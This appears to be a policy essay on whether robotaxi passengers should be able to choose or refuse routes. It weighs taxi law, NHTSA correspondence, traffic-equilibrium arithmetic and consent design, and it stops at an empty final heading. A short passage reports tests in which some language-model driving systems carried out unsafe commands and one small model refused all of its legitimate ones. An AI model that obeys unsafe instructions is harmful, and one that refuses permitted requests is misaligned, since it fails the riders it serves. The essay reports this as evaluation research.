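Timing is a harder problem. A passenger has time to look at a detour and refuse it if the router receives notice of the closure a mile ahead. But if the car first detects the closure at the cones, it may have to turn within seconds, too soon for the passenger to refuse unless the car has somewhere safe to wait.

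Another way to avoid constant questions would be to let riders set their preferences in advance. Fossa thinks this would help only up to a point, because preferences change with the situation. The woman who avoids a neighbourhood may want to go straight through it if she needs a hospital or is late for an important meeting. Another user may accept routes based on her shopping data on most days, but not when she is late for work. If they were driving, they could decide on the spot. This seems to me more like an argument for choosing during the trip than an argument against choice.

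Fossa leaves the question open, partly because giving each user detailed control could make it harder to manage traffic as a whole. He also assumes that users own their cars, and says that shared ones would need a separate discussion. The right to choose a route can't depend on ownership, though. Owners have an obvious claim to decide how their cars are used, but taxi passengers in New York and Lichfield can also direct the driver, and like robotaxi passengers they have only bought a ride.

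### When there is no driver to instruct

The existing rights may not carry over to driverless cars. New York's duty falls on the driver, whom the rules define as the holder of a city licence, and a driverless car has no such person to fine. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle running under the new passenger permits does not count as a taxi or private hire vehicle for any purpose, so a council's rules for taxi drivers don't apply to it.

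The Act leaves room for a replacement. Permits can include obligations for the operator, and nothing obvious would stop the government from making route requests one of them. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of each local licensing authority. According to the government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), an authority that wants changes should ask for them before the formal request arrives, because after that it has six weeks to answer yes or no. A council that cared about route choice could presumably raise it at that earlier stage.

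Occupants of self-driving cars could be given a taxi passenger's right to choose the route, even though the cars can't use every road. A taxi driver can use almost any public road, while a self-driving car must stay within its operational design domain, which under the British guidance could be a list of streets. But a taxi passenger's right has limits too. New York restricts it to reasonable and lawful requests, and no passenger can insist on going under a bridge too low for the taxi. A street outside the domain is a similar case, and the occupant could still choose among the streets inside it.

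Unlike the height of a bridge, a vehicle's operating domain is a limit the company can change, so an operator that found route requests a nuisance could declare more streets out of bounds. The right to choose a route would mean little unless someone outside the company could check its reasons for excluding streets.

A car's operating domain restricts a right to refuse a route less than a right to choose one. The occupant doesn't have to know which other streets the car can drive, because the car can look for another route itself, turn back or wait. If the detour is the only way to continue, the occupant must accept it or end the trip, which is roughly the choice riders have today.

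### When occupants disagree

Cheltenham's byelaw gives the right to the hirer, while New York's rule gives it to the passenger. These are usually the same person in an ordinary taxi, but a robotaxi's account holder may be at home, or may be one of several passengers who want different routes.

Letting the hirer choose the route would settle most disagreements, but it would be a bad rule if the hirer were, for example, a controlling partner. Instead, every occupant could be allowed to refuse a detour. Anyone in a Waymo can already stop the trip for everybody, which is more drastic. If the occupants between them refused every route, the car could fall back on the hirer's choice or pull over.

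Route choice is harder when strangers share a car, because none of them has an obvious claim to decide for the rest. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a similar problem with data that concerns several people at once, and ask policymakers to work out how to resolve conflicts over it.

Danaher's rationality condition is a reasonable place to start for a child riding alone, since a fifteen-year-old can probably compare routes and a six-year-old probably can't. A parent could choose a young child's route before the trip but can't see what is happening in the street. So it might be best to let the child refuse a detour, and to have the refusal start a call to the parent or a staff member, who could ask what is wrong before anyone picks another route.

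## The case for leaving the route to the vehicle and its operator

Google argued against giving occupants control of self-driving cars years before it sold rides in them. On 12 November 2015 Chris Urmson, who directed its self-driving car project (now Waymo), wrote to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency. Google planned a car without a steering wheel or pedals, but federal safety standards were written on the assumption that every car had a human driver who used such controls. Google (2015) asked the agency to interpret the standards in a way that would let it leave the controls out.

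### What Google asked and what NHTSA answered

Google argued, roughly, that a car is less safe when both an occupant and the system can drive it. An occupant with a brake pedal could brake, on purpose or by accident, when the system would have kept going, and one with a steering wheel might try to steer against the system. Google thought even a headlamp switch was a hazard, because an occupant who turned the lights off would endanger people in other vehicles too. The letter supports these claims by reasoning and cites no tests with occupants.

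In its reply of 4 February 2016, NHTSA (2016) described Google as concerned that even information about what the system was doing could be harmful, because occupants might then try to override its decisions. Google had put this more mildly in its own letter, writing that occupants did not need the dashboard information but that it planned to show them the required warning lights anyway.

NHTSA agreed to treat the self-driving system, rather than any occupant, as the "driver" of the car Google described, and agreed that no federal standard expressly required a steering wheel. But the brake standard required a foot control, and the lighting standard required a turn signal that a person could cancel by hand and a headlamp switch that the driver worked by hand or foot. The agency said it could not remove those requirements through interpretation, so Google would need new rules or an exemption.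 For some other requirements, such as controls within the driver's reach, the agency accepted the system as the driver but had no test for whether the car complied.

NHTSA left open whether an occupant's override would be dangerous. It wrote that it understood Google's argument about turn signals, and left the matter to rulemaking or an exemption. It warned that it might change or revoke its answers, which applied only to the facts in Google's letter. It was slightly more favorable to giving occupants information, agreeing that they could benefit from seeing some of the car's status.

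Both letters are about driving controls, not routes. NHTSA's reply quotes its 2013 definition of full self-driving, in which a person provides "destination or navigation input" but isn't expected to be available for control. The definition separates guiding the trip from driving the car, though it doesn't give anyone a right to choose streets.

### From the brake pedal to the street

An occupant who presses a brake pedal acts on the car directly, perhaps halfway through a turn. When an occupant asks for another street, the planner gets a new instruction, but the system still does all the steering and braking. Google's worry about two drivers therefore applies to route requests only if the choice of street can itself make a trip more dangerous, however well the system drives.

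An occupant's choice of route can sometimes be dangerous, since a street may have a layout that the system handles badly or may lead to a flooded underpass. This supports operator control only if the operator knows which streets these are and the occupant doesn't. The argument is stronger if the danger isn't the occupant's alone to accept.

The argument that the operator knows better than the passenger where the car can drive is fairly strong. Google told NHTSA that its cars would drive only on roads it had mapped in detail. The law professors Smith and Wansley (2026) point out in *Regulating Robotaxis* that all the cars in a fleet run copies of the same system, so in a sense they have the same driver. If one car gets into trouble on a street, the operator can keep the rest away. A passenger may have driven that street for twenty years and not know whether the system can drive it. Last week's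 ride isn't a reliable guide either, because the roads and conditions the system is designed to handle may have changed since.

But the operator's knowledge can be out of date too. The street or the software may have changed since the fleet last drove there. Smith and Wansley note that a change meant to fix one problem can introduce new errors, so a good record on a street is weaker evidence once the software has been updated. In 2015, Google assured NHTSA that its system would respond properly even to new construction zones. In 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly entered construction zones, CBS News reported.

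An operator may also leave out a street for reasons other than danger. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) treats the choice of roads as a design problem in which the operator picks part of the road network and a fleet size together, within an infrastructure budget and limits on the fleet's time. A rider can't tell from the app whether the company excluded a street because it is dangerous or because it wasn't worth the money.

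The operator's knowledge matters much more when an occupant imposes a route than when they refuse one. An imposed route may send the car somewhere it can't cope. A refusal leaves the planner to find another route, but it can still be dangerous if it comes late. A car that has already reached traffic cones might have to stop in a live lane while it looks for another way, so the operator would have a good reason to stop accepting refusals past a certain point.

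### People outside the car

If a rider cuts past a school to save 3 minutes, the children on the pavement bear part of the risk, as do roadworkers when a car passes their works. An occupant can accept a risk to themselves for a quicker trip, but not on behalf of other people.

Smith and Wansley expect many of the harms from robotaxis to fall on people who do not develop, run or ride in them. They consider pollution, congestion and loss of privacy but not crash injuries, to which the same reasoning applies.

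The operator answers to regulators, though it hasn't asked the children either. Smith and Wansley describe how the federal government and states such as California demand more from developers of automated driving than from ordinary drivers, including wider reporting of incidents and, in some states, much higher insurance. A passenger who picks a street files no reports and may never take that trip again.

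That is a good reason to let the operator refuse to use a street its cars can't drive safely, but a weaker reason to stop a rider from choosing between two streets its cars already use every day. If the street past the school is safe enough when the planner picks it to save time, it's hard to see why it becomes too dangerous when a passenger asks for it. If it isn't safe enough, the planner shouldn't use it either.

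### When a closure diverts a thousand cars

Even if every street were equally safe, people choosing for themselves could slow each other down. Suppose a closure diverts 1,000 cars onto two possible routes (the figures are invented). The long way always takes 20 minutes. The short street takes 10 + *x*/50 minutes when *x* cars use it, so it takes about 10 minutes when nearly empty and longer as it fills.

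If everyone chooses freely, drivers keep moving to the short street as long as it is quicker. They stop when 500 cars are on it, because everyone's trip then takes 20 minutes (10 + 500/50 on the short street) and switching no longer saves time.

Traffic researchers call this a Wardrop equilibrium, after John Wardrop, who described it in 1952. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, define it as a state in which all the routes in use take the same time and no unused route is quicker. Nobody can therefore save time by switching routes alone.

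A planner who wanted the lowest total time would count the delay that each car causes to others. One more car on the short street slows every other car there by a fiftieth of a minute, or 1.2 seconds. With 500 cars on the street, that comes to about 10 minutes of delay for other people, on top of the driver's own 20. The same car on the long way would cost only its own 20. The planner should therefore move cars off the short street until the two costs match:

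10 + *x*/50 + *x*/50 = 20

This gives *x* = 250. The 250 cars on the short street take 15 minutes, and the other 750 take 20.

| Cars on the short street | Time on the short street | Time on the long way | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (free choice) | 20 min | 20 min | 20 min |
| 300 (50 riders refuse the plan) | 16 min | 20 min | 18.8 min |
| 250 (lowest total) | 15 min | 20 min | 18.75 min |

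The price of anarchy is the total travel time under free choice divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 20,000 ÷ 18,750, or about 1.07, so free choice takes about 7% more time than the best plan. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 when travel times rise linearly with traffic, as they do on this short street.

The 750 people on the long way are no worse off than under free choice, when their trip would also take 20 minutes. But each of them could save almost 5 minutes by switching, and if 250 of them did, the whole benefit would disappear. An operator who wanted the lower average might therefore not want to let them switch.

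If only 50 switched, though, the average would rise by 3 seconds. The traffic argument is therefore much stronger against a right that many riders would use at once than against an occasional refusal. *The Futility of Being Selfish* (2020) reports a similar result from simulations on random networks. Selfish rerouting left traffic close to the best overall result when the roads were quiet and few users were selfish, but far from it when many were.

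### How much one fleet can do

No operator controls all 1,000 cars. Suppose 100 of them are robotaxis and the operator sends every one the long way. Human drivers see that the short street is quicker and switch to it until it carries 500 cars, and everyone takes 20 minutes again. In this example the operator cannot reduce travel times until it controls more than half of the cars, because until then at least 500 other drivers are left to fill the short street. To reach the lowest total travel time, it needs to control 750.

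On real networks, a central controller may need to direct a smaller share of the traffic. *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents* (2017) calculated that the share needed to reach the lowest total travel time was between 13% and 53% on a wide range of road networks. Even 13% is a lot for a robotaxi company. Smith and Wansley put Waymo's share of ride-hailing trips within San Francisco at 22% in late 2025, but ride-hailing is only part of the traffic. The fleet could matter more on particular streets. One of the two professors was riding in a Waymo that couldn't change lanes because another Waymo beside it didn't make room, and there were more Waymos ahead and behind.

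If riders could refuse a route, the operator would need an even larger share of the traffic. In *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks* (2023), which models live route advice, the less closely drivers follow the advice, the more of them must receive it before traffic reaches the optimum.

An operator could get some of the benefit without overruling anyone. Waymo's cars in San Francisco drive without a passenger more than 40% of the time, according to Smith and Wansley. The operator could send empty cars the long way first, since no passenger would lose the 5 minutes.

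### What happens when some cars consider the rest

Yi and Wei model traffic in which human drivers minimise their own travel time and self-driving cars minimise total travel time. They prove that adding such cars can lower the total, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on the network. The total never rises if every route passes through the same junctions in the same order and drivers choose only among parallel roads between them. In a more complex network of six roads, total travel time rose as the share of self-driving cars grew from zero to about 5%. Those cars moved to a slower road to reduce the total, but they lost more time there than the other drivers saved. In another version of that network, total travel time fell overall as the share grew, but stayed flat over some ranges.

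Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, ran a more realistic simulation with 1,035 vehicles on the street network of Ingolstadt, in Germany. Simulated human drivers first chose among four routes each for 300 days, until their habits settled. Self-driving cars then replaced 40% of them and learned their own routes by trial and error over 10,000 simulated days. The researchers rewarded each car according to the formula

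*reward = −(own travel time) − β × (delay to others)*

The delay a car causes others was measured by running the day again without it and comparing everyone else's travel times. When β is zero, the cars' routing is purely selfish.

Selfish self-driving cars made human drivers' trips 1.7% longer than before the switch, while their own became 3.7% shorter. When the self-driving cars were more considerate, with β at 0.1, human drivers' trips were only 1.1% longer, and the self-driving cars' trips were very slightly shorter than when they were selfish. Average travel time for all vehicles fell by 0.5% with selfish cars and 0.9% with considerate ones. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 improved the result for human drivers by another 0.1 percentage points, but worsened it by 1.3 points for self-driving cars and 0.5 points for traffic as a whole.

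These effects are small. On a 20-minute trip, 1.7% is about 20 seconds. The cars also had 10,000 days to learn the same trips on the same open roads, which they would not have during a closure. The study is decent evidence that the objective set for routing software matters, but not that a rider who refuses one detour does noticeable harm.

The gains also don't depend on putting one company in charge. In the Ingolstadt simulation, each car learned independently. Yi and Wei prove that, under a common assumption about how delays grow with traffic, considerate cars reach the same equilibrium whether a central controller routes them all or each car decides for itself. Central control does allow some extra tools, such as changing when cars set off, which *Integrated Balanced and Staggered Routing in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025) combines with spreading them over different roads.

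### Whether the operator would aim for the lowest total

The traffic argument depends on the operator wanting to reduce everyone's travel time. But Brown and Das report that self-driving systems in practice often copy the selfish routing of human drivers. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) gives the economic reason: a robotaxi operator collects the fares and pays for the fleet, but doesn't pay for all the congestion it causes. If its customers want to arrive sooner, it has an incentive to send them down the short street, so taking the choice away from them doesn't help other drivers.

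A city could change the operator's incentives with a toll, and the same toll would change occupants' incentives too. In the two-road example, a toll on the short street equal to the value of 5 minutes of people's time would make the two routes equally attractive when 250 cars use the short street. Riders in a hurry could pay, and the rest would take the longer route. Brown and Das note that voters have repeatedly rejected such charges as unfair or unnecessary. However, New York introduced a congestion charge in January 2025, and Smith and Wansley call its first results promising.

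### Who gets sent the long way

The plan with the lowest total travel time can leave some people worse off than free choice would. The two-road example doesn't show this, because no trip there ever takes more than 20 minutes. In a model of Barcelona, *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (2025) found that the plan with the lowest total made the average trip longer for 17% of the pairs of starting points and destinations. The paper proposes ruling out any plan that does this. It also discusses paying the losers out of the winners' gains, but considers this unlikely to succeed.

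The burden can fall on even fewer cars, and their passengers might reasonably ask why theirs were chosen. In one version of the Ingolstadt experiment, Psarou and colleagues rewarded only the most influential tenth of the self-driving cars for considering others. Those cars were 0.2% slower than the human drivers they replaced, while the selfish ones were 4.2% faster.

Taking turns would help when the same people travel every day. If the 1,000 drivers faced the closure on four days and each used the short street once, everyone would average 18.75 minutes. But many closures last only an evening, and a visitor who takes one robotaxi ride would never get a turn. The operator's plan would give these people a longer trip than some others, and the operator would owe them at least an explanation.

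### Surveillance and security

A central router needs each car's location and destination to spread traffic across the streets. A robotaxi operator already has this information for its own fleet, since it sells the trips, so routing those cars centrally adds little surveillance. The larger traffic gains would probably need one controller for several fleets and many private cars, and that controller would hold a record of much of a city's movements.

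Professors Smith and Wansley already worry about what the companies do with the data they have. Courts have issued warrants to robotaxi companies for sensor data. Waymo says it generally shares such data with police only under a warrant or court order, but Smith and Wansley point out that, apart from some open records requests, nobody has independently verified this.

A shared router would also be a single point of failure, because a hacker or an engineer's mistake could send every car to the same blocked street. Smith and Wansley argue that competing companies make a city more resilient, since if an attack forced one to ground its fleet, another could pick up the stranded riders. A shared router would weaken that protection. Letting occupants refuse a route would restore only a little of it, since a passenger may not notice the problem until the car is already stuck in traffic.

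## The case for limited choice among routes the operator approves

The middle position divides the decision according to what each party knows best. The operator, which usually knows better than the occupant where its cars can drive, lists approved routes, meaning those it already accepts as within the operational design domain. The occupant, who knows better which streets she would rather avoid, picks one or refuses them all and ends the trip. She can't add a street to the list, so she has no override.

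### A taxi rule from Maryland

Montgomery County, Maryland, has a similar arrangement for taxis. Unless the passenger asks for a specific route, the driver must take the most direct one. If a less direct route might be quicker because of traffic, the driver may suggest it, but the passenger decides whether to take it.

Montgomery County is an inexact precedent because passengers there can ask for any route, which is closer to full occupant choice. If a passenger ignores the driver's suggestion, the driver can stay on the direct route. A closure may block that route, so a procedure for robotaxis also needs a rule for when nobody answers.

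Some navigation systems for human drivers let the driver decide whether to take a detour. Volvo Cars' *Choosing a detour* describes a system that shows the detour's distance and travel time. The driver can accept the detour by tapping it or starting to drive it, or tap an X to keep the old route. Driving into the detour shows agreement because the driver is steering, so a robotaxi passenger hasn't agreed to a detour just because the car takes it. Mapbox's *DashRouteClosureNotificationAcceptanceStrategy*, part of a toolkit for navigation apps, has one setting that lets the driver choose among alternatives after a closure and another that reroutes automatically.

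### Drawing up the list

nuTonomy's *Route planning for an autonomous vehicle*, a patent from a self-driving car company, comes close to the middle position. The computer removes roads that the car can't drive safely or reliably, and the router searches the rest. It may then present one or more good routes to the rider, or to a remote worker, "for selection or approval".

Whether a road stays approved can depend on the car and the time of day. A junction may be too wide for the sensors to see across after sunset, or a hill too steep for them to see over. At roadworks, the software may fail to detect a worker's hand signals. The system can also tag places where cars have driven badly and avoid them once the number of incidents passes a threshold.

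A route's approval can lapse if the operator changes the domain during the trip. Each route offered on the screen therefore needs an expiry time, and the car should check the route again when the occupant taps it.

Inventors have also designed route menus for cars with drivers. *Providing alternative routing options to a rider of a transportation management system* describes a system that computes several routes, for example by cost, time or traffic, and lets the rider select one. *User control of alternate routes*, by Leung, Woolley and colleagues, addresses conflicts when the driver prefers a different route. In a robotaxi, the operator's list of approved routes replaces the driver's preferences. Both documents are patents, so they are not evidence that any service works this way.

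### Asking about a detour

A workable consent procedure for detours would have to specify when to ask occupants, what to show them, how long to wait, what to do if they don't answer, and what happens if they refuse.

The car should ask only when the occupant has something to decide. If only one approved route remains, showing it next to a stop button is more honest than asking a question with one answer. If two similar streets differ by a minute, the question probably isn't worth the interruption. *Predictive Rerouting of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a simulation study, applies similar limits to the cars' own decisions. Several of the methods it compares require a relative improvement of 20% before they change a route, then wait 60 seconds before changing it again, and allow each car at most six optional changes. Under a 20% rule for prompts, a car with 15 minutes left to drive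 wouldn't ask about differences below 3 minutes. The car should also ask when a detour leaves a lit main road for a dark lane, even if the difference in time is small.

The screen should show the extra time, the kind of road and whether the fleet has driven it. *Suggesting a route based on desired amount of driver interaction*, another patent, already describes similar labels, which mark the parts of each proposed route that the car can drive by itself. A Waymo's screen doesn't need to show the price, since detours don't change it.

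The time available for an answer is roughly

*T = d/v − m*

where *d* is the distance to the last point at which the car can still take either route, *v* is its speed, and *m* is the time it needs to signal, slow down and change lanes.

If nobody answers, the car should take the approved route its planner ranks highest, as it would today. Otherwise, a car whose passenger is asleep would stay parked at the cones. The trip record should list the silence as no response rather than as the passenger's agreement.

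If the occupant refuses a route, the car should offer another approved one. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models a planner that accounts for some travellers rejecting its advice. The model assigns them a default route to the same destination, so refusing changes only their path. If the occupant refuses every route, the car could wait somewhere legal if a closed road will reopen soon, or stop where she can safely get out.

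The car could also suggest a better place to stop, such as a nearby station instead of a dark kerb. It could use the method in *Destination changes in autonomous vehicles*, an Uber patent by Bartel, Levandowski and colleagues (2021), which checks whether the car can reach a passenger's new destination and then suggests one. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's utilities regulator, its support staff can now arrange a replacement ride after an interrupted trip. That may not help someone who has refused every route, because the next Waymo would offer the same routes.

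### A quiet street with time to spare

Suppose a car is driving at 20 miles per hour, or about 9 metres per second, when it learns of a closure 900 metres ahead. It needs 10 seconds to prepare for a turn, so the occupant has about 90 seconds to answer. The screen shows two approved routes (the figures are invented):

| Route | Extra time | Kind of road | Fleet's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back street | 3 min | Narrow, unlit | A few trips this month |
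| Main road | 6 min | Busy, lit | Every day |

If the operator adds a 4-minute penalty for unfamiliarity, the 3-minute drive by the back street counts as 7 minutes and the main road counts as 6, so the car takes the main road by default. Because the operator has already accepted the back street as safe enough, the occupant can select it instead and get home 3 minutes sooner.

She might prefer to speak. *A Voice and Pointing Gesture Interaction System for On-Route Update* (2019) describes a simulated prototype in which a user can tell the car to take a particular exit, much as they would tell a taxi driver. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an autonomous taxi that rewords each request as a single instruction and asks the passenger to confirm it before acting, which is a useful precaution. The system only handles requests to go faster,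 drive more carefully or stop, but the same exchange would suit a request such as "not down there", and 90 seconds is enough time for it.

If she refuses both routes, the car pulls over on the quiet street and asks whether she wants to wait or get out.

### Eight seconds before a ramp

Now suppose the car is on a freeway at 65 miles per hour, or 29 metres per second, and learns that the road is closed some way ahead. It could leave at an exit 400 metres away or carry on to the last exit before the closure, where traffic is queueing. The operator approves both. The car would reach the nearer exit in about 14 seconds and needs 6 of them to change lanes and slow down, which leaves 8 for the occupant. (The case is hypothetical for Waymo's riders while the company's freeway trips are suspended.)

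Eight seconds may be too short for a rider who is reading, because they have to notice the prompt and then work out what it means. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) tested how people respond to suggestions from a simulated self-driving car about avoiding collisions, overtaking and choosing routes. Participants took 3.5 seconds on average to press a key, but they had practised and knew that every 40-second trial would include a question.

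Instead of presenting a menu, the car should announce that it is leaving at this exit and show one button for staying on until the next. It should ignore a tap that comes after the 8 seconds, because swerving back out of an exit lane is more dangerous than either route. The occupant can't refuse both exits, since the car would then have to stop on the freeway. Once the car reaches a street where it can stop, it can ask her again with more time. Better still, it could ask before joining the freeway whether she would rather leave early or sit in a queue.

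### Two occupants who disagree

Two friends share a car that one of them booked, and it offers a back street and a main road. The friend who booked picks the back street, but the other refuses it. A simple rule would let the person who booked choose among the routes nobody has refused, so the car would take the main road.

If two friends share a car with two approved routes and each refuses a different one, no route is left. The car could then connect them to a member of staff and, if they still disagree, stop where it is safe to get out. If one gets out, that person's refusal no longer counts and the other can continue. One person could use refusals to strand the other, so staff should be able to speak to both before anyone leaves.

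The car also has to identify who refused. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on commands from drivers, passengers, children and unknown speakers, but assumed that the car had already identified the speaker's role. A separate button at each seat would identify the person more reliably than a voice from the back. *Vehicle destinations* (Jimenez Hernandez and Perez Barrera, 2019), a Ford patent, describes a system that sends destination requests to the car owner's phone or other device. That is reasonable for a destination, but an absent owner may not respond in time to a question about a detour.

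### When stopping is more dangerous than the detour

A right to refuse is of little use if the car then stops somewhere worse than the street the occupant wanted to avoid. The industry has worked on this problem for emergencies. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019) recommends that a car first look for an immediately available place out of traffic. If it finds none, it should make a controlled stop in its lane, where it might stay until the operator lets it move. Because stopping in the lane could leave people in fast traffic, the paper suggests discouraging casual use of the stop control with warning labels, careful placement or a design that requires two motions. It leaves open whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop once it has begun.

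The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Passenger-Initiated Emergency Trip Interruption* (2020) recommended that every driverless fleet vehicle have an emergency stop, an emergency call or both. In WardsAuto's *Paving the Way for Passenger Options in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the consortium's director, Edward Straub, explained that the stop button brings the car to a controlled halt, while the call reaches fleet staff, who can reroute the car or have it pull over. He compared both to the buttons in a lift, which let riders stop or ask for help without controlling the lift. The consortium says Waymo and Zoox joined it in 2023.

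According to the practice, the industry has no consensus on how much control to give passengers. But in the summary by ANSI (2020), the American standards institute, emergency features should be noticeably different from ordinary interruptions such as route changes.

A button for refusing a detour should be separate from the emergency stop and should never stop the car in a lane open to traffic. As with today's pull-over buttons, the car may have to enter the street the occupant refused before it can stop, and the screen should display this before she taps the button.

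### Predicting what people will refuse

A planner could avoid some refusals by choosing routes that people are likely to accept. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, built one for cars that a person can take over. They showed 100 people online videos of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. After each video, they asked whether people would take the wheel and how far they trusted the car. In the resulting model, the chance that a person leaves the car in control is

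*p = 1 / (1 + e^−x)*, with *x = b × s + (1 − b) × f*

Here *b* is the person's belief that the car will cope, from 0 to 1, *s* is the score for success and *f* is the score for failure. For a pedestrian, the scores are 3 and −9. Someone who thinks the car has a 75% chance of coping has *x* = 0 and is equally likely to take over or leave the car alone. At 90%, *x* is 1.8 and the chance of leaving the car alone rises to about 86%. Belief grows with trust, and trust tends to grow when people leave the car alone and watch it succeed.

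The planner that accounted for trust chose a route on which the car encountered the truck first and the pedestrian last, while a planner that ignored trust put the pedestrian first. In a driving simulator, 11 people rode each route, and those on the trust-based route took over less often and were generally more positive about the car. The groups were small, and all participants were licensed drivers with a steering wheel. Robotaxi passengers, who can only refuse, may behave differently.

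*Who Responds When the Driver Is Gone?* (2026) goes further and describes a system that infers the passenger's state from signs such as fidgeting or checking a watch. The system uses this to adjust the route and the driving, but the safety constraints stay fixed. In one example, it drives more aggressively for an anxious parent on the way to school.

Both methods could reduce how often people need to be asked what they want, but neither is equivalent to asking. A parent may fidget because the car already feels too fast. An operator that can predict refusals could pick the route people are least likely to refuse, even if another would suit them better.

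### Requests the car must turn down

If occupants can ask for routes in ordinary speech, the car must recognise which requests to reject. Recent tests give mixed results. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) presents a driving system that received 138 commands in English and Chinese. It blocked all 23 unsafe ones, such as a command to run a red light, and none of the safe ones.

*Language2Drive* (2026) gave seven other systems six unsafe instructions, including tailgating and parking in an occupied bay. One system behaved safely in five cases, and three behaved safely in none. Only two systems carried out unsafe instructions, three times in total, so obedience wasn't the main problem. Six cases are too few to rank the systems, and none involved choosing a route.

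Afroze and colleagues tested five language models on 202 commands. For each command, the model had to choose one of seven responses, which included carrying it out, refusing it and asking for confirmation. The best model matched the reference answer 89.1% of the time. Even the three strongest models each wrongly carried out two or three of the 161 commands that needed a different response. When the researchers gave one small model only general safety advice, it refused all 41 commands it should have carried out. The researchers conclude that a separate layer should check every command before the car acts.

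An approved list is a check on a language model's mistakes. The model may misunderstand "go by the park", but the router will still reject any street that isn't on the list, so the mistake should usually add minutes to the trip without making it less safe.

In *VehicleArena*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on driving and passenger requests together. The models drove simulated cars, and a simulated passenger could make requests about routes, speed and cabin equipment but could not change the destination. A guide available to the models tells them to refuse to open a door while the car is moving, explain why and suggest stopping first. Separate software keeps the door from opening anyway. A model loses 10 points out of 100 for entering a closed road, the same as for turning without a signal, which seems lenient after what happened in California.

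Removing the passenger raised the share of completed trips from 48.2% to 59.8% for one model and from 50% to 63.4% for another. This is weaker evidence for excluding passengers than it appears, because the deadlines normally allowed only 10 seconds' margin. In about four in ten of the trips that failed with a passenger but succeeded without one, the passenger had asked the car to drive slowly. Someone who asks a taxi to slow down in fog doesn't consider a slightly late arrival a failure.

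### Whether the list is a real choice

Supporters of full occupant choice can object that the operator decides which routes to offer. It could offer one sensible route and one absurd one, or leave out every street it finds inconvenient.

A regulator could compare the routes an operator offers occupants with the routes its cars take when no occupant chooses. If the cars use a street one evening without an occupant choosing it, the operator should have to offer it that evening to any occupant whose trip it suits, or give a reason for not doing so. The regulator could find most breaches from trip records, without understanding the route-planning software. The comparison would miss streets that the whole fleet avoids, so the operator should also have to justify those exclusions.

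*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) raises the harder question of whether a machine should refuse a command that endangers its user even if the user accepts the risk. Under the middle position, a car will refuse any street that isn't on the list. This is easy to defend when other people share the danger, but harder when the occupant risks only a long wait. The operator should therefore keep such streets on the list with a warning about the delay.

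### Too many questions

Supporters of operator control can object that people who see the same prompt every day will stop reading it. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, participants followed suggestions about routes more often than those about overtaking or avoiding a collision. The paper plausibly links this to the lower risk of route suggestions, but a habit of accepting prompts would produce much the same result.

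Limiting prompts would help, as would a default that needs no tap. An operator could also look at how people answer. If almost everyone accepts a certain kind of detour within a second, the prompt is probably useless, and the car could show the change without asking.

### Consent and blame

Both camps have reason to worry that operators will use a passenger's choice of route as an excuse. After a crash on a back street, the operator could point out that the passenger chose it and had seen a note that the fleet rarely drove there. The legal effect of that choice is a separate question, but the procedure for choosing a route can at least avoid encouraging the excuse.

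When an occupant chooses between a dark street and a slower one, she shouldn't have to certify that either is safe, because the operator made that judgement when it put both on the list of approved routes. The screen therefore shouldn't ask her to "accept the risk" of a route, and the operator shouldn't offer the dark street if it isn't willing to take responsibility for it.

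## Whether an unfamiliar route can be shown to be safe

A list of approved routes can settle whether a street is safe only if approval rests on similarly strong evidence for every street on the list. If the evidence for a rarely driven street is as good as for the main road, an occupant who refuses that street gains little safety, though she may have other reasons to refuse. If the evidence is weaker, the car exposes her to a risk that nobody has measured, and asking for her consent doesn't tell her how large it is.

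To validate a system is to gather evidence that it is acceptably safe in the conditions where it will be used. An unfamiliar route contains a stretch that the fleet has rarely or never driven, or conditions in which nobody has tested the system. Operators therefore have to use evidence from similar places to argue that the system is safe there, because their record on the route itself isn't enough.

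### Why operators can't test street by street

Suppose a fleet drives *n* miles without an injury crash. If the true rate is *r* crashes per mile and crashes happen independently, the chance of such a clean record is

*e^(−rn)*

The probability of seeing no crashes falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A rate above 3/*n* would have produced at least one crash more than 95% of the time, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

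To show that the injury crash rate is below an assumed target of 4 per million miles, the fleet must drive 750,000 miles without an injury crash. On a half-mile street, that is 1.5 million passes, which would take about 41 years at 100 passes a day. A single injury crash in that time would raise the requirement to almost 1.2 million miles.

Software updates would weaken the record long before then. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, made this point about Waymo's statistics, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

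The same arithmetic limits how useful it is to show an occupant the fleet's record on a street. Twenty crash-free trips along a half-mile street total 10 miles, which only rules out rates above 0.3 crashes per mile, or 75,000 times the target. A note that the fleet drove there a few times this month is some evidence that the map is current, but almost none about the risk of a crash.

By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 10.7 million miles in Austin without a human driver, over 14 times the 750,000 in the example. That is enough to estimate a crash rate for the whole city, though not for any one street in it.

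### Testing kinds of situation

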